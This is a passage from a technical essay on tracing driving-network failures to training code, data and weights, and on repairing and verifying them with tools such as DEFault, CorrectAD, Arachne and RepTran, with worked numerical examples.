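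Anthropic still investigates why models behave in unwanted ways. Lindsey lists these investigations as one of the reasons for the change and says the team has recently put considerable effort into them. Each investigation starts from a particular incident and can stop once it has explained it, so it doesn't need a complete map of the network. The same is true of debugging a car. If an engineer establishes that the network represents the stopped vehicle correctly up to one layer but later layers don't use that representation, the finding is useful even if most of the network's features remain unnamed.

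Work on language models suggests a way to narrow the search further. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original to find those behind a behaviour that the retraining had introduced. This comparison requires no labels. When labels are available, a trained probe may still be the better tool, because the neurons in their models were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If a car braked for stopped vehicles before a software update and no longer does, its developer has both sets of weights, and the older network is an almost ideal donor because it can process exactly the same images. This works only if the two networks represent the scene similarly, which is more likely after brief additional training than after training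 from scratch.

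## Tracing the failure to training code and training data

When a car drives worse after a software update, its developer can compare the old and new training program, recordings and objective (the quantity that the program minimises or maximises), as well as the weights. A defect in any of the first three can affect every layer, so there may be no single faulty layer to find. If the update changed the image-processing code, the recordings and the penalty for late braking, the developer can restore the previous version of one at a time and retrain to see whether the driving improves. But each test takes a full training run, and if the failure was there from the start, there is no good version to restore.

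### Faults in the training program

Many faults in training programs are ordinary mistakes in code or settings. In a driving network, they might look like this:

| Fault | Example | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong loss function (the formula for the error) | It measures only sideways errors, so the network never learns when to slow down | The loss falls normally |
| Learning rate too high | Each adjustment of the weights overshoots | The loss jumps up and down |
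| Wrong activation function | The last layer can only produce accelerations above zero, so the car cannot brake | The loss stops falling early |
| Too few epochs (passes through the data) | Training ends too soon | The loss is still falling at the end |
| Wrong preprocessing | Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 255 in the car | None during training |

Tools for finding such faults mostly monitor the training run. DeepLocalize (2021) records the loss, weights, gradients (which show how the error changes as each weight changes) and activations, and compares them with a list of known symptoms. DeepFD (2022) replaced the list with machine learning. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepFD's developers put faults into working programs, trained the faulty and correct versions, and computed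 160 statistics from each run. Three classifiers learned to recognise five types of fault from these statistics.

Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this approach with a tool called DEFault. They started with 60 programs from the programming forum Stack Overflow and turned them into 14,652 variants, about two thirds of them faulty. DEFault works in three stages:

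1. A classifier decides from measurements of the training run whether the program is faulty.
2. Seven further classifiers each check for one category of fault, such as the loss function, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) or the layers.
3. For faulty settings, DEFault names the setting, such as the learning rate. For faulty layers, it uses SHAP to rank properties of the network's design, such as the number of neurons.

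In one example, DEFault diagnosed a program that was supposed to sort pictures of car crashes into minor, moderate and severe. The program was right about 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Its last layer had the wrong number of neurons and the wrong activation function, and its loss function didn't suit a choice among three classes. DEFault found all three faults.

On 52 real faulty programs, DEFault identified at least one correct fault category in 63% of cases, compared with 52% for DeepFD, a difference of six programs, and 13% for DeepLocalize. Real faults were much harder than those Jahan and colleagues inserted themselves, on which DEFault had reached 92%. Different faults can also produce the same symptoms. In a case study, DEFault correctly reported three fault categories but wrongly reported the optimiser as a fourth, probably because the wrong loss function had disturbed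 the same measurements.

### More than one correct repair

The test collections also have problems. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), 34 of the 52 faults in DeepFD's collection came from DeepLocalize's, so good results on both are not independent evidence. Humbatova and colleagues used a curated version of DeepFD's collection in which only 9 of 58 faults had proved reliably reproducible. They added 13 artificial faults and compared four tools.

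They also questioned whether each fault has only one correct repair. If a network learns too slowly, raising the learning rate may work as well as doubling the number of epochs. They searched for alternatives by changing one setting at a time, training each new version ten times and keeping those that did at least as well as the known repair. On average, they found 69 alternatives for each artificial fault and 28 for each real one.

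Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, later gave the same 22 programs to the language model GPT-4. Recall here is the share of a program's faults that the tool named:

| Tool | Recall with one accepted repair | Recall with alternatives accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 |
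| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 had the advantage of usually listing five to ten possible problems, and more than half of the fault types it named were wrong. It may also have seen the answers to the real faults in training, because those faults came from Stack Overflow. But it did better on the artificial faults, whose answers nobody had posted there, so memory is unlikely to explain its whole lead. UMLAUT recommended the same activation function for the last layer in 20 of the 22 programs, although most already used it.

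None of these tests included a driving network. The collection contained a small one for steering a car in a simulator, but Kim and colleagues excluded it from the comparison because DeepDiagnosis could not process it, and from the repair tests because a single experiment took more than 48 hours.

### Larger networks

Many driving networks, including UniAD, use transformers, which combine information from different pieces of the input through a mechanism called attention. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested the older tools on two types of text transformer. DEFault had an F1 score of 0.57 on one type and 0.70 on the other. Half of the training runs were faulty, so a tool that labeled every run faulty would have scored 0.67.

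Their new tool, DEFault++, scored 0.83 and 0.91. It takes measurements in each component of the transformer, such as how much attention goes to padding that should be ignored, and combines them using a graph of which component feeds which. It then predicts which component is faulty and why. It found the right component for eight of 11 real faults and the right cause for four.

One of these faults would be easy to misdiagnose in a driving network. A program merged three sets of weights into one to save time, but later training still adjusted the three old sets, which no longer affected the output. Training finished without an error, but the model's behaviour did not change. If the same fault occurred in a driving network, an engineer who retrained it on scenes with stopped vehicles and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that it needed more scenes.

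A diagnosis can be useful even if it is partly wrong. Jahan and colleagues asked 21 people to choose repairs for four faults, with or without the tool's diagnosis. For three of the faults, the diagnosis had the right component but the wrong cause. Participants chose the right repair for these three faults in 26 of 33 cases with the diagnosis and in 16 of 30 without it.

The models in this study had 66 to 125 million weights and did not process images. Applying DEFault++ to a driving network would require training its classifiers on many deliberately faulty runs of a similar network. The study used 5,556 runs, which would take 15 years to complete one after another if each lasted a day. A developer could use a much smaller version of the network instead, but might then miss faults that occur only when training is spread over many computers.

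A bigger obstacle is that these tools look for faults that make a network worse overall. DEFault, for instance, was trained on programs that were labeled faulty only if their average accuracy dropped significantly. A network that drives well but sometimes ignores a stopped vehicle could pass as correct. DEFault also doesn't cover faults in the data. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) describes FL4Deep, a tool that covers data faults and mismatches between the libraries installed for training and for use. It did better on both kinds of fault than the tools it was compared with. An engineer who suspects a preprocessing fault can also run the same recorded image through the training program and the car's software and compare the resulting numbers.

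### Finding weak categories of training data

If the training program is correct, the recordings may contain too few examples of some situation. Engineers can look for such gaps by grouping failures and comparing failure rates. Suppose that a network approaches a stopped vehicle 1,000 times in a simulator and fails to brake 20 times (the numbers are invented):

| Stopped vehicle | Approaches | Failures | Failure rate | Share of stopped vehicles in the training data |
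|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lights on, day | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 70% |
| Brake lights on, night | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 26% |
| Brake lights off, day | 100 | 8 | 8% | 3.5% |
| Brake lights off, night | 50 | 7 | 14% | 0.5% |

Fifteen of the 20 failures involve vehicles without brake lights, which are rare in the training data. An engineer who grouped the failures only by day and night would have found failure rates of 1.6% by day and 3% at night, and might have collected more night recordings, most of which would have shown vehicles with their brake lights on.

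The more categories an engineer tries, the more of them will look weak by chance. If the engineer tries 200 categories of 20 approaches each, and the true failure rate is 2% in all of them, about 12 categories will have two or more failures, an observed rate of at least 10%. The engineer should therefore test a suspicious category on new drives before collecting data for it.

### Scoring single training examples

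Influence estimates work without categories. They predict how an output would change if the developer removed one training example and trained the network again. Koh and Liang popularised them for neural networks in 2017. In one common form, the estimate is

change in *f* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

where *f* is the output, such as the braking strength in the failed scene, *n* is the number of training examples and *L*(*z*) is the error on example *z*. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. *H* is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient of the average error itself changes with the weights.

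A model with a single weight shows how this works. It always brakes with strength *θ*, and training minimises the average of ½(*θ* − *y*)² over ten recordings, where *y* is how hard the driver braked. Nine drivers braked at 4 metres per second squared, and the tenth changed lanes instead of braking. Training gives the average, *θ* = 3.6. Here ∇*f* and *H* are both 1, and the gradient for the tenth recording is 3.6 − 0 = 3.6. The estimated effect of removing it is therefore 3.6/10, an increase of 0.36 in braking strength. Retraining without it would give *θ* = 4, an increase of 0.4. For each of the other recordings, the estimate is −0.04. The tenth recording weakens the braking most, although its driver did nothing wrong.

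For a network with 100 million weights, *H* would have 10¹⁶ entries and occupy about 40 petabytes, so practical methods approximate it or avoid it. One alternative uses copies of the network saved during training. For each copy, it multiplies the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the failed scene and by the learning rate, then sums the results over all the copies. With 3 million training examples and ten saved copies, this still requires computing 30 million gradients.

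Influence scores can miss the fault in two situations. If 5,000 similar recordings together taught the network to drive on, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score. If the network failed because the data contains no stopped vehicles without brake lights, there is no example to score. An engineer may then find only recordings that made the failure slightly more or less likely.

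Researchers have started to apply these methods to control. *IF-CPS* (2026) uses influence functions for a pendulum, a simulated lunar lander and a heating and cooling system. *CUPID* (2025) uses them to select training data for robots, and *PAD* (2026) examines the value of training data for driving policies. A pendulum is much simpler to control than a car with six cameras. A convincing test for driving would plant some bad recordings in a large training set, check whether the scores identify them, and then retrain without them to see whether the failure disappears.

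### When the objective rewards a shortcut

A network can also fail even when the program is correct and every recording shows good driving. In shortcut learning, it picks up a rule that works on the training data but not in general, such as braking only for brake lights. In causal confusion, a related problem in imitation learning, the network bases an action on something that merely accompanies it in the recordings rather than on the driver's reason for it.

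A network can learn to use the car's own past motion as a shortcut. Suppose that a 100-second recording has ten frames per second, and the driver brakes once, for four seconds. A rule that repeats whatever the driver did in the previous frame is wrong in only two of the 1,000 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, but a car that followed it would never start to brake.

Published driving benchmarks have this problem too. Gagvani and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which planners scored well in open-loop tests using little more than the car's own past motion. One reason is that much recorded driving is uneventful. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows a car driving straight ahead. On such stretches, a planner that continues at the current speed will often be close to the human driver's trajectory.

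An engineer can check a benchmark by training a small network on past motion alone. If the small network scores about as well as the full network, the benchmark is a poor test of whether the full network uses its cameras. Measuring errors only around the moments when the driver starts to brake or turn makes the comparison more informative.

To test the network itself, the engineer can combine images and past motion in ways that rarely occur together in the recordings. Gagvani and colleagues varied these inputs separately to measure their effect on internal features. For the stopped vehicle, the current speed should be the same in all four combinations:

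| Camera images | Past motion | A network that responds to the vehicle | A network that continues its past motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | Steady speed | Brakes | Drives on |
| Stopped vehicle | Slowing down | Brakes | Brakes |
| Empty road | Steady speed | Drives on | Drives on |
| Empty road | Slowing down | Drives on | Brakes |

Only the first and last rows distinguish the two networks. If the network takes in several seconds of video, the video also shows how the car has been moving, so the engineer should have a simulator render a matching video for each row. A closed-loop drive then shows whether the network ever starts braking by itself.

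A developer who has found the shortcut still doesn't know which part of the training setup is at fault. The objective counts every frame equally, the recordings contain few frames in which braking begins, and the network receives its past motion as an input. The developer could change any of these. Gagvani and colleagues kept the past motion but fed it in only at the start, to make it harder for the network to plan without using its view of the road.

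### CorrectAD: from failures to new training data

Ma and colleagues, from Westlake University and the carmaker Li Auto among others, automated the step from failures to new recordings. Their system, CorrectAD, works as follows:

1. It runs the planner on recorded scenes and collects those in which the planned trajectory leads to a collision.
2. GPT-4o, a model that can read images, looks at the camera views with the planner's output drawn on them. It decides whether the cause lies in the foreground, the background or the weather, and then describes it in more detail.
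3. A language model turns the description into a request for data, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings.
4. The system searches the training data for scenes that fit the request and takes their descriptions and layouts, including the positions of the road and other vehicles.
5. A video generator called DriveSora produces new videos for all six cameras from these layouts. The positions of the vehicles are already known, so nobody has to label them.
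6. The planner trains further on the old and new data, and the process starts again.

The three categories in step 2 came from only 27 failures. Experts wrote ten explanations for each and voted for the best three, and a program grouped the keywords. After three rounds of CorrectAD, the results for UniAD on nuScenes were as follows. The table also shows versions with parts of the system removed:

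| Additional training data | Collision rate | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original UniAD) | 0.31% | 1.03 m |
| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% | 1.09 m |
| Generated videos without failure analysis | 0.31% | 1.06 m |
| Failure analysis without generated videos | 0.29% | 1.03 m |
| Both (CorrectAD) | 0.19% | 0.98 m |

The collision rate fell by 39%, and the comparison suggests that the data helped because it was both new and chosen to match the failures. For VAD, the rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%, a smaller change than random copies caused in UniAD, so it could easily be due to chance.

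Two of the headline results are weaker than they look. Ma and colleagues say that CorrectAD corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes, but the number of failed scenes fell by only 36%, from 22 to 14, and four of the 14 were new. Of the 16 failures in the previous round, 10 remained, which is also 62.5%. They also report 27% fewer collisions for Li Auto's own network, but the results for that network include no collision rates. They do include trajectory errors, which fell by 27%, from 0.85 to 0.62 metres.

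The explanations from step 2 also deserve some scepticism. In one example, both the experts and GPT-4o blamed a collision partly on a slippery road. But the test was open loop, meaning the network's outputs did not move the car, so tyre slip could not have contributed. Rain may well have made the scene harder to see, and more videos of rain may help. The success of the retraining is better evidence for the choice of data than for the explanation of any particular failure.

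### Diagnosing one crash

A module localisation method such as DVCA can take one failed drive and return the message that led to the collision, but an engineer still has to use that message to find the faulty code. Diagnosing a problem in the training data or objective identifies something the engineer can change directly, such as the share of unlit stopped vehicles in the recordings, but the diagnosis usually applies to a class of failures rather than a single drive.

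Tracing a single crash to the training code or data is difficult because training involves chance. Two runs with the same code and data can produce networks that fail in different scenes if they start from different random weights. If the crash disappears after the engineer adds recordings and retrains, the recordings may have helped, or the new network may have turned out differently by chance. To find out, the engineer would have to train several networks with the new recordings and several without them, giving the second group the same amount of additional training on other data, and compare how often each group crashes. Ten networks would be enough to show a large difference, but training ten networks large enough to drive is a very expensive way to explain one crash. Changing the weights directly is cheaper, but it leaves the training data and code unchanged.

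Modular stacks have the same problem when the faulty module is a learned network. In the LAV example, the braking network reacted to a red lorry as if it were a traffic light. Its developers could look for similar lorries in the training data, add more and retrain, though they would be just as unsure whether they had found the cause. But they would have to retrain only that network, and they could label each new image "no need to brake". For an end-to-end network, they would need a good trajectory for every new scene, and retraining could change how the car drives in any other situation.

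## Repairing the network and checking the diagnosis

Retraining is the usual way to repair a driving network, but cheaper repairs exist, and an engineer can try most of them before anyone knows exactly what caused the failure. They differ in how much diagnosis they need and in what else they can break:

| Repair | Diagnosis it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The defect in the training code, or the kind of scene the recordings lack | Any behaviour, because every weight changes |
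| Fine-tuning (brief further training) on selected scenes | The kind of scene in which the car fails | Driving in scenes that the fine-tuning data leaves out |
| Changing a few weights | Failed cases with a correct output for each, and a ranking of the weights | Other decisions that depend on the same weights |
| Suppressing a feature while the car drives | A feature whose removal helps | Every scene in which the feature was useful |
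| Adding a guard outside the network | A rule that recognises dangerous trajectories | Safe manoeuvres that the rule rejects by mistake |

CorrectAD's further training on generated videos belongs in the second row. Motzkus and Bernhard's suppression of three features belongs in the fourth, and its side effect was that the car made less progress.

Adding a guard requires the least diagnosis because it leaves the network unchanged. Shaw and colleagues describe a proposed safety layer with a second trajectory planner. If the main planner's trajectory is not feasible, the car follows the last safe one. This may not help with a stopped vehicle, because a trajectory that looked safe two seconds ago may depend on the lane being empty. In that case, the guard itself has to detect the vehicle.

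*PatchNAS*, by Fang, Li and colleagues, leaves the original network intact and repairs suspected failures by sending only those inputs through a small additional network. This protects the cases that already work, as long as the system can tell which inputs are likely to fail.

### How Arachne chooses and changes weights

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, applied the logic of fault localisation to the weights of image classifiers. Their tool needs a set of images that the network gets wrong, the correct labels for them, and a set that it gets right. For every weight, it computes two quantities:

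- The gradient loss measures how strongly the network's error changes when the weight changes.
- The forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the output. It is the weight's share of the input to the next neuron, multiplied by that neuron's influence on the result.

Arachne computes both on the failing images and on an equally large sample of correct ones, and combines the results:

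score = value on failing images / (1 + value on correct images)

A weight with a gradient loss of 6 on failing images and 1 on correct ones scores 6/(1 + 1) = 3. A weight with values of 8 and 7 scores 8/(1 + 7) = 1. The second weight affects the failures more, but changing it would also disturb much of the network's correct behavior. Tarantula makes the same comparison for lines of code, but it uses only whether each line runs, whereas a weight can matter to any degree.

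Each weight now has two scores. Arachne keeps a weight only if no other weight scores higher on both. In the tests, this left between 8 and 14 weights on average.

It then looks for better values by differential evolution, a search that keeps a pool of 100 candidate patches and improves them over up to 100 generations. To make a new candidate, it takes three existing ones and computes

*v* = *x*₁ + *F* × (*x*₂ − *x*₃)

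for the weights it wants to change, with *F* between 0.5 and 1. If the three candidates have values of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 for one weight and *F* is 0.5, the new value is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The new candidate replaces an old one if its fitness is at least as high:

fitness = (sum of scores on correct images) + *α* × (sum of scores on failing images)

An image scores 1 if the patched network labels it correctly and 1/(1 + loss) if it doesn't, so a near miss earns more than a bad one. The factor *α*, normally 10, sets how many correct images the search may sacrifice to repair one failure. (The first version of *Arachne* used a different search method and changed only weights in the last layer.)

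### What Arachne repaired and what it broke

One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's most common error was labeling cats as dogs. Arachne's patches corrected 83% of the errors used in the search and 71% of errors of the same kind in new images.

The patch had large side effects with *α* at 10. Accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. The network seems to have become more likely to answer "cat", not better at telling cats from dogs. A driving network could similarly pass a test on stopped vehicles by braking more readily for everything. With *α* at 1, both changes in accuracy were below six points.

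Sohn and colleagues also tried to repair a random mixture of errors, using three ways of choosing the weights:

| Choice of weights (CIFAR-10) | Errors corrected | Correct images broken | Net change in correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14 |
| Gradient loss only | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103 |
| Random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9 |

The paper's text gives the share of broken images in the first row as 0.3%, but its table gives 3.1%, and only the table's figure fits the net change. Choosing weights by gradient loss alone repaired more errors than using both scores, but it also broke many more images. Localisation therefore helped here mainly by limiting the damage. Changing a dozen randomly chosen weights did little harm or good, since so few weights rarely have much influence when picked at random.

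### Recomputing suspicion and weighing dangerous errors

Arachne ranks the weights once, before the search. But the ranking depends on the network's current weights and on which inputs currently fail, and the search changes both. Suppose that 12 of 20 failures depend mostly on weight A and the other 8 on weight B, so A ranks first. Once a new value for A has corrected the 12, changing A further can do little for the remaining 8, and the search should move on to B. The new value may also make the network fail on inputs it used to handle correctly, and the original ranking does not account for those failures.

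*Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with a tool called AdRep. According to Shaw and colleagues, AdRep re-evaluates each weight's suspiciousness during the repair, because fixing one problem can shift the failure to another scenario.

A related tool, DistrRep, deals with errors that differ in how dangerous they are. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that DistrRep localises each type of misclassification separately, searches for a patch for each, and merges the patches according to preset risk levels. Those levels can decide whether a patch counts as an improvement. Suppose a patch prevents 6 failures to brake but causes 40 cases of needless braking. The patch is a net improvement if a failure to brake counts ten times as much as needless braking (60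 − 40 = +20), but a net loss if it counts five times as much (30 − 40 = −10).

### Repair results from 2025 and 2026

You and colleagues compared 16 repair methods on five image classification tasks, with the same data split for all of them. They kept the images for repair, for choosing the best patch and for the final test separate, which some of the original studies had not done. The average results were:

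| | Retraining and fine-tuning | Changing single layers | Changing selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 14.8% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Test images newly wrong | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Methods corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 combinations of method and task, and ten of those involved retraining or fine-tuning. The averages also leave out attempts that failed completely. One method, Apricot, corrected over 70% of the errors in a tiny network for handwritten digits but only 2.6% in a medium-sized network. It reduced the largest network's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, so it has no result there. Arachne corrected about 0.3% of the largest network's errors. That network had 249 layers and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, which is still a simpler job than driving.

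*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) did much better on a narrower task. It repairs vision transformers, which are closer to the networks in current driving systems. It multiplies Arachne's two scores by a third score, which is high for neurons that are strongly active on failing images and whose activity varies differently on failing and correct images. Across 18 tests, RepTran corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on average and took about eight minutes, while Arachne corrected 17.1%.

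These figures are compatible with the much lower ones from the comparison of 16 methods, because Ishimoto and colleagues targeted one kind of error at a time, such as images of one class that the network assigns to another, while You and colleagues counted all errors. Arachne also corrected 61.3% of errors when it targeted single types, but only about a tenth of a random mixture. An engineer should therefore sort the failures and repair one kind at a time. Each RepTran test set had only 8 to 42 targeted errors, so a single image could change a result by up to 12 percentage points.

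You et al. reduced the side effects of a repair by running the old and new networks together and averaging their confidence in each class. The same method could be used with a network that scores candidate trajectories. Averaging the trajectories themselves would be dangerous, because if one network chose to pass a stopped vehicle on the left and the other on the right, the average path would run straight into it.

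### Repairing a network that controls a vehicle

All 16 methods came from image classification, where each image has one correct label. A driving network produces a trajectory many times a second, and usually no single trajectory is correct. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built ContrRep for this situation. It repairs neural networks that control physical systems, and it judges each candidate patch by running the whole system and checking the result against a written requirement. For a car, the requirement might be to stay at least two metres from every other vehicle. The *Summary of Search Based Repair of DNN Controllers* lists the tool's inputs as the requirement, passing and failing tests, and some faulty weights, which someone has to find beforehand.

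Running the whole system to test each candidate repair takes a long time. A search as large as Arachne's tries up to 10,000 candidates. If each had to complete 40 five-minute drives, the search would take 33,000 hours of simulation, or almost four years on one computer. Lyu and colleagues used a shortcut to speed up the search, but a developer of a large driving network would probably still have to reject most candidates with a quick open-loop test and simulate only the rest.

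### Where a fact is and where to change it

All methods that change selected weights assume that the best place to repair a network is where a localisation method finds the problem. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the input and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring the activations in one place brings back the right answer, researchers infer that the model stores the fact there. ROME, an earlier editing method, used causal tracing to choose where to write a new fact.

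Hase and colleagues found that they could change a fact by editing weights in a different place from where tracing had located it. The tracing results did not show which layer would be best to edit, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or amplifying it. In one variant, success was somewhat related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

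*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit to one part of a network shows that the behaviour was located in that part. In its example, carefully optimised edits at random places in a language model could be as effective as further training of the whole model.

Both papers study language models, and nobody has yet published the same test for a driving network. But the same could happen there. For example, a developer could repair the network that misjudged distances at night in either of two stages. Arachne's results are consistent with this, since its ranking found weights where a small patch could change the output, and these need not be the weights that were set wrongly in training.

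### What a repair says about the diagnosis

A successful repair is therefore weak evidence for a diagnosis unless repairs elsewhere would have failed. Suppose that an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault is in layer 12. A patch to layer 12 would work with a probability of 80% if this is right, and 60% if it is wrong, because later layers can adapt to the change. If the patch works, the probability that the diagnosis is right rises only to

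0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 57%

If patches work in only 10% of cases where the diagnosis is wrong, the same success raises the probability that the diagnosis is right to 89%. The engineer can estimate how often patches work despite a wrong diagnosis by applying patches of the same size, with the same amount of searching, to several other layers. If those patches work just as well, the success in layer 12 is weak evidence of where the fault is.

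A failed repair doesn't refute the diagnosis either. The search may have stopped too early, or the patch may have included too few weights. In the first version of the example, where patches work in 80% of cases if the diagnosis is right and 60% if it is wrong, a failure lowers the probability that the diagnosis is right from 50% to 33%. Adding training data can also fail when the diagnosis is right. If the car still ignores stopped vehicles without brake lights after the developer adds 200 recordings of them, the recordings may have been the right kind but too few.

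A diagnosis is easier to test by checking its other predictions. If the network brakes only for brake lights, the car should also fail to stop for a vehicle with broken lights in good daylight, and it may brake for lights on a parked car beside the road. The engineer can check both without changing the network. For many purposes, though, a repair that works is enough even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong, provided the engineer has checked the repair properly.

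### Checking a repair

The check has four steps, and the engineer should run the old network alongside the new one in each of them:

1. Rerun the failed case several times. If the failure occurred in only some runs, one clean run proves little.
2. Test similar cases that played no part in the repair, such as the same scene with a lorry, in the rain or on a bend.
3. Test cases that used to pass, including ones that seem to have nothing to do with the failure.
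4. Let the car drive in closed loop. If it now brakes earlier, it will meet situations that the recordings don't contain, such as a car close behind that has to brake hard.

Suppose that a test collection contains 20 failures to brake for a stopped vehicle and 10,000 cases that the network passes. A repair corrects 18 of the 20 failures and breaks 1% of the passing cases:

| | Failures before | Failures after |
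|---|---|---|
| 20 cases that used to fail | 20 | 2 |
| 10,000 cases that used to pass | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 20 | 102 |

The repair fixed 18 of the 20 known failures (90%) but caused 100 new ones, so the total is about five times as high. To keep the total from rising, the repair could cause at most 18 new failures in the 10,000 cases, or 0.18%. It might still be worthwhile if the old failures were collisions and the new ones are slightly harsh stops. Each old failure would have to be at least 100/18, or about 5.6, times as bad as each new one.

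An automatic search could easily choose this patch. Apart from partial credit for near misses, Arachne's fitness function with *α* at 10 gives the patch 18 × 10 = 180 points for the corrected cases and subtracts 100 for the broken ones. RepTran's function divides each sum by the number of cases in its group, so even with *α* at 1, the patch gains 18/20 = 0.9 and loses 100/10,000 = 0.01. This division keeps a large set of passing cases from outweighing a few failures, but it also gives each passing case very little weight.

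Some of the 100 new failures may be due to chance. If the unchanged network would fail 0.4% of the 10,000 cases on a second run, about 40 of the 100 would be expected without the repair. Chance can also make the repair look more effective than it is on the 20 original failures, because the engineer selected them for having failed once. If each occurs in 70% of runs, the old network would pass about six of them in a rerun. Running both networks several times on all the cases separates these effects from those of the repair.

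Retesting a small sample of passing cases would not be enough. If the engineer retests 300 and all pass, the repair could still have broken as many as 1% of all passing cases. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below the break-even point of 0.18%, the engineer needs about 1,700 cases with no new failures. The repair's success rate is also uncertain. If the 20 failing cases are a fair sample of such failures, correcting 18 of them is compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%, and the rate will probably be lower on new cases if the engineer used these 20 to make the repair.

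Driving all 10,020 cases once in closed loop, at five minutes each, takes 835 hours, or about five weeks on one computer. The engineer can split the work across many computers. The engineer can also compare the two networks' trajectories on recordings first, then simulate only the cases in which they differ noticeably, plus a random sample of the rest. Looking at the new failures together helps. If most are hard stops beside parked cars, the repair has probably just made the network brake more readily.

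### Testing the localisation methods themselves

To test a localisation method, researchers need failures whose cause they already know. These can come from past bug fixes, where the lines that developers changed are taken as the cause, or from faults that researchers inject themselves. The tests of DVCA and HINT on the Apollo stack used both.

A driving network seldom has a history that shows which changes corrected a failure. Retraining changes nearly every weight, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't reveal which changes mattered. More basically, Sohn and colleagues consider it debatable whether such a network contains a fault at all, because developers expect a trained network to make some errors, whereas a fault in code is a programmer's mistake. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that a benchmark of the causes of such errors was impossible to make, but in the later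 version they say only that making one may not be easy.

They therefore injected faults by picking one influential weight at random and adding noise to it until at least 0.1% of the test images got a different label. Then they checked how high Arachne ranked that weight. On a network that classifies pictures of clothes, Arachne's ranking had an AUROC of 0.9945, compared with 0.9237 for gradient loss alone and 0.47 for a random order.

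The network has about 79,000 weights, so when one is faulty, an AUROC of 0.9945 means that more than 400 others (0.55%) rank above it on average. The faulty weight may still have ranked first in many cases, but Arachne changes only about eight weights in this network. In a network with 100 million weights, the same score would leave 550,000 above the faulty one. A single noisy weight is also an unusually simple fault, and Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that many weights usually contribute to an error together.

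Even when the known answer is precise, other answers may also be good. For faulty training programs, Humbatova and colleagues found dozens of alternative repairs that worked as well as the recorded one. A network probably has far more, so a method that misses the layer with the injected fault may still have found a good place for a repair. Researchers should score methods separately on finding the fault and on finding a place where a patch works.

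A more realistic test would introduce the fault through training. A developer could take a network that brakes reliably, freeze every layer except one, and train that layer on simulator recordings in which drivers pass through stopped vehicles, until the network no longer brakes for such vehicles. The fault would then involve thousands of weights but lie in a known layer, and the original network would serve as both a correct version for comparison and an ideal source of activations for patching. Failures that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find, because it adjusts all the layers at once.
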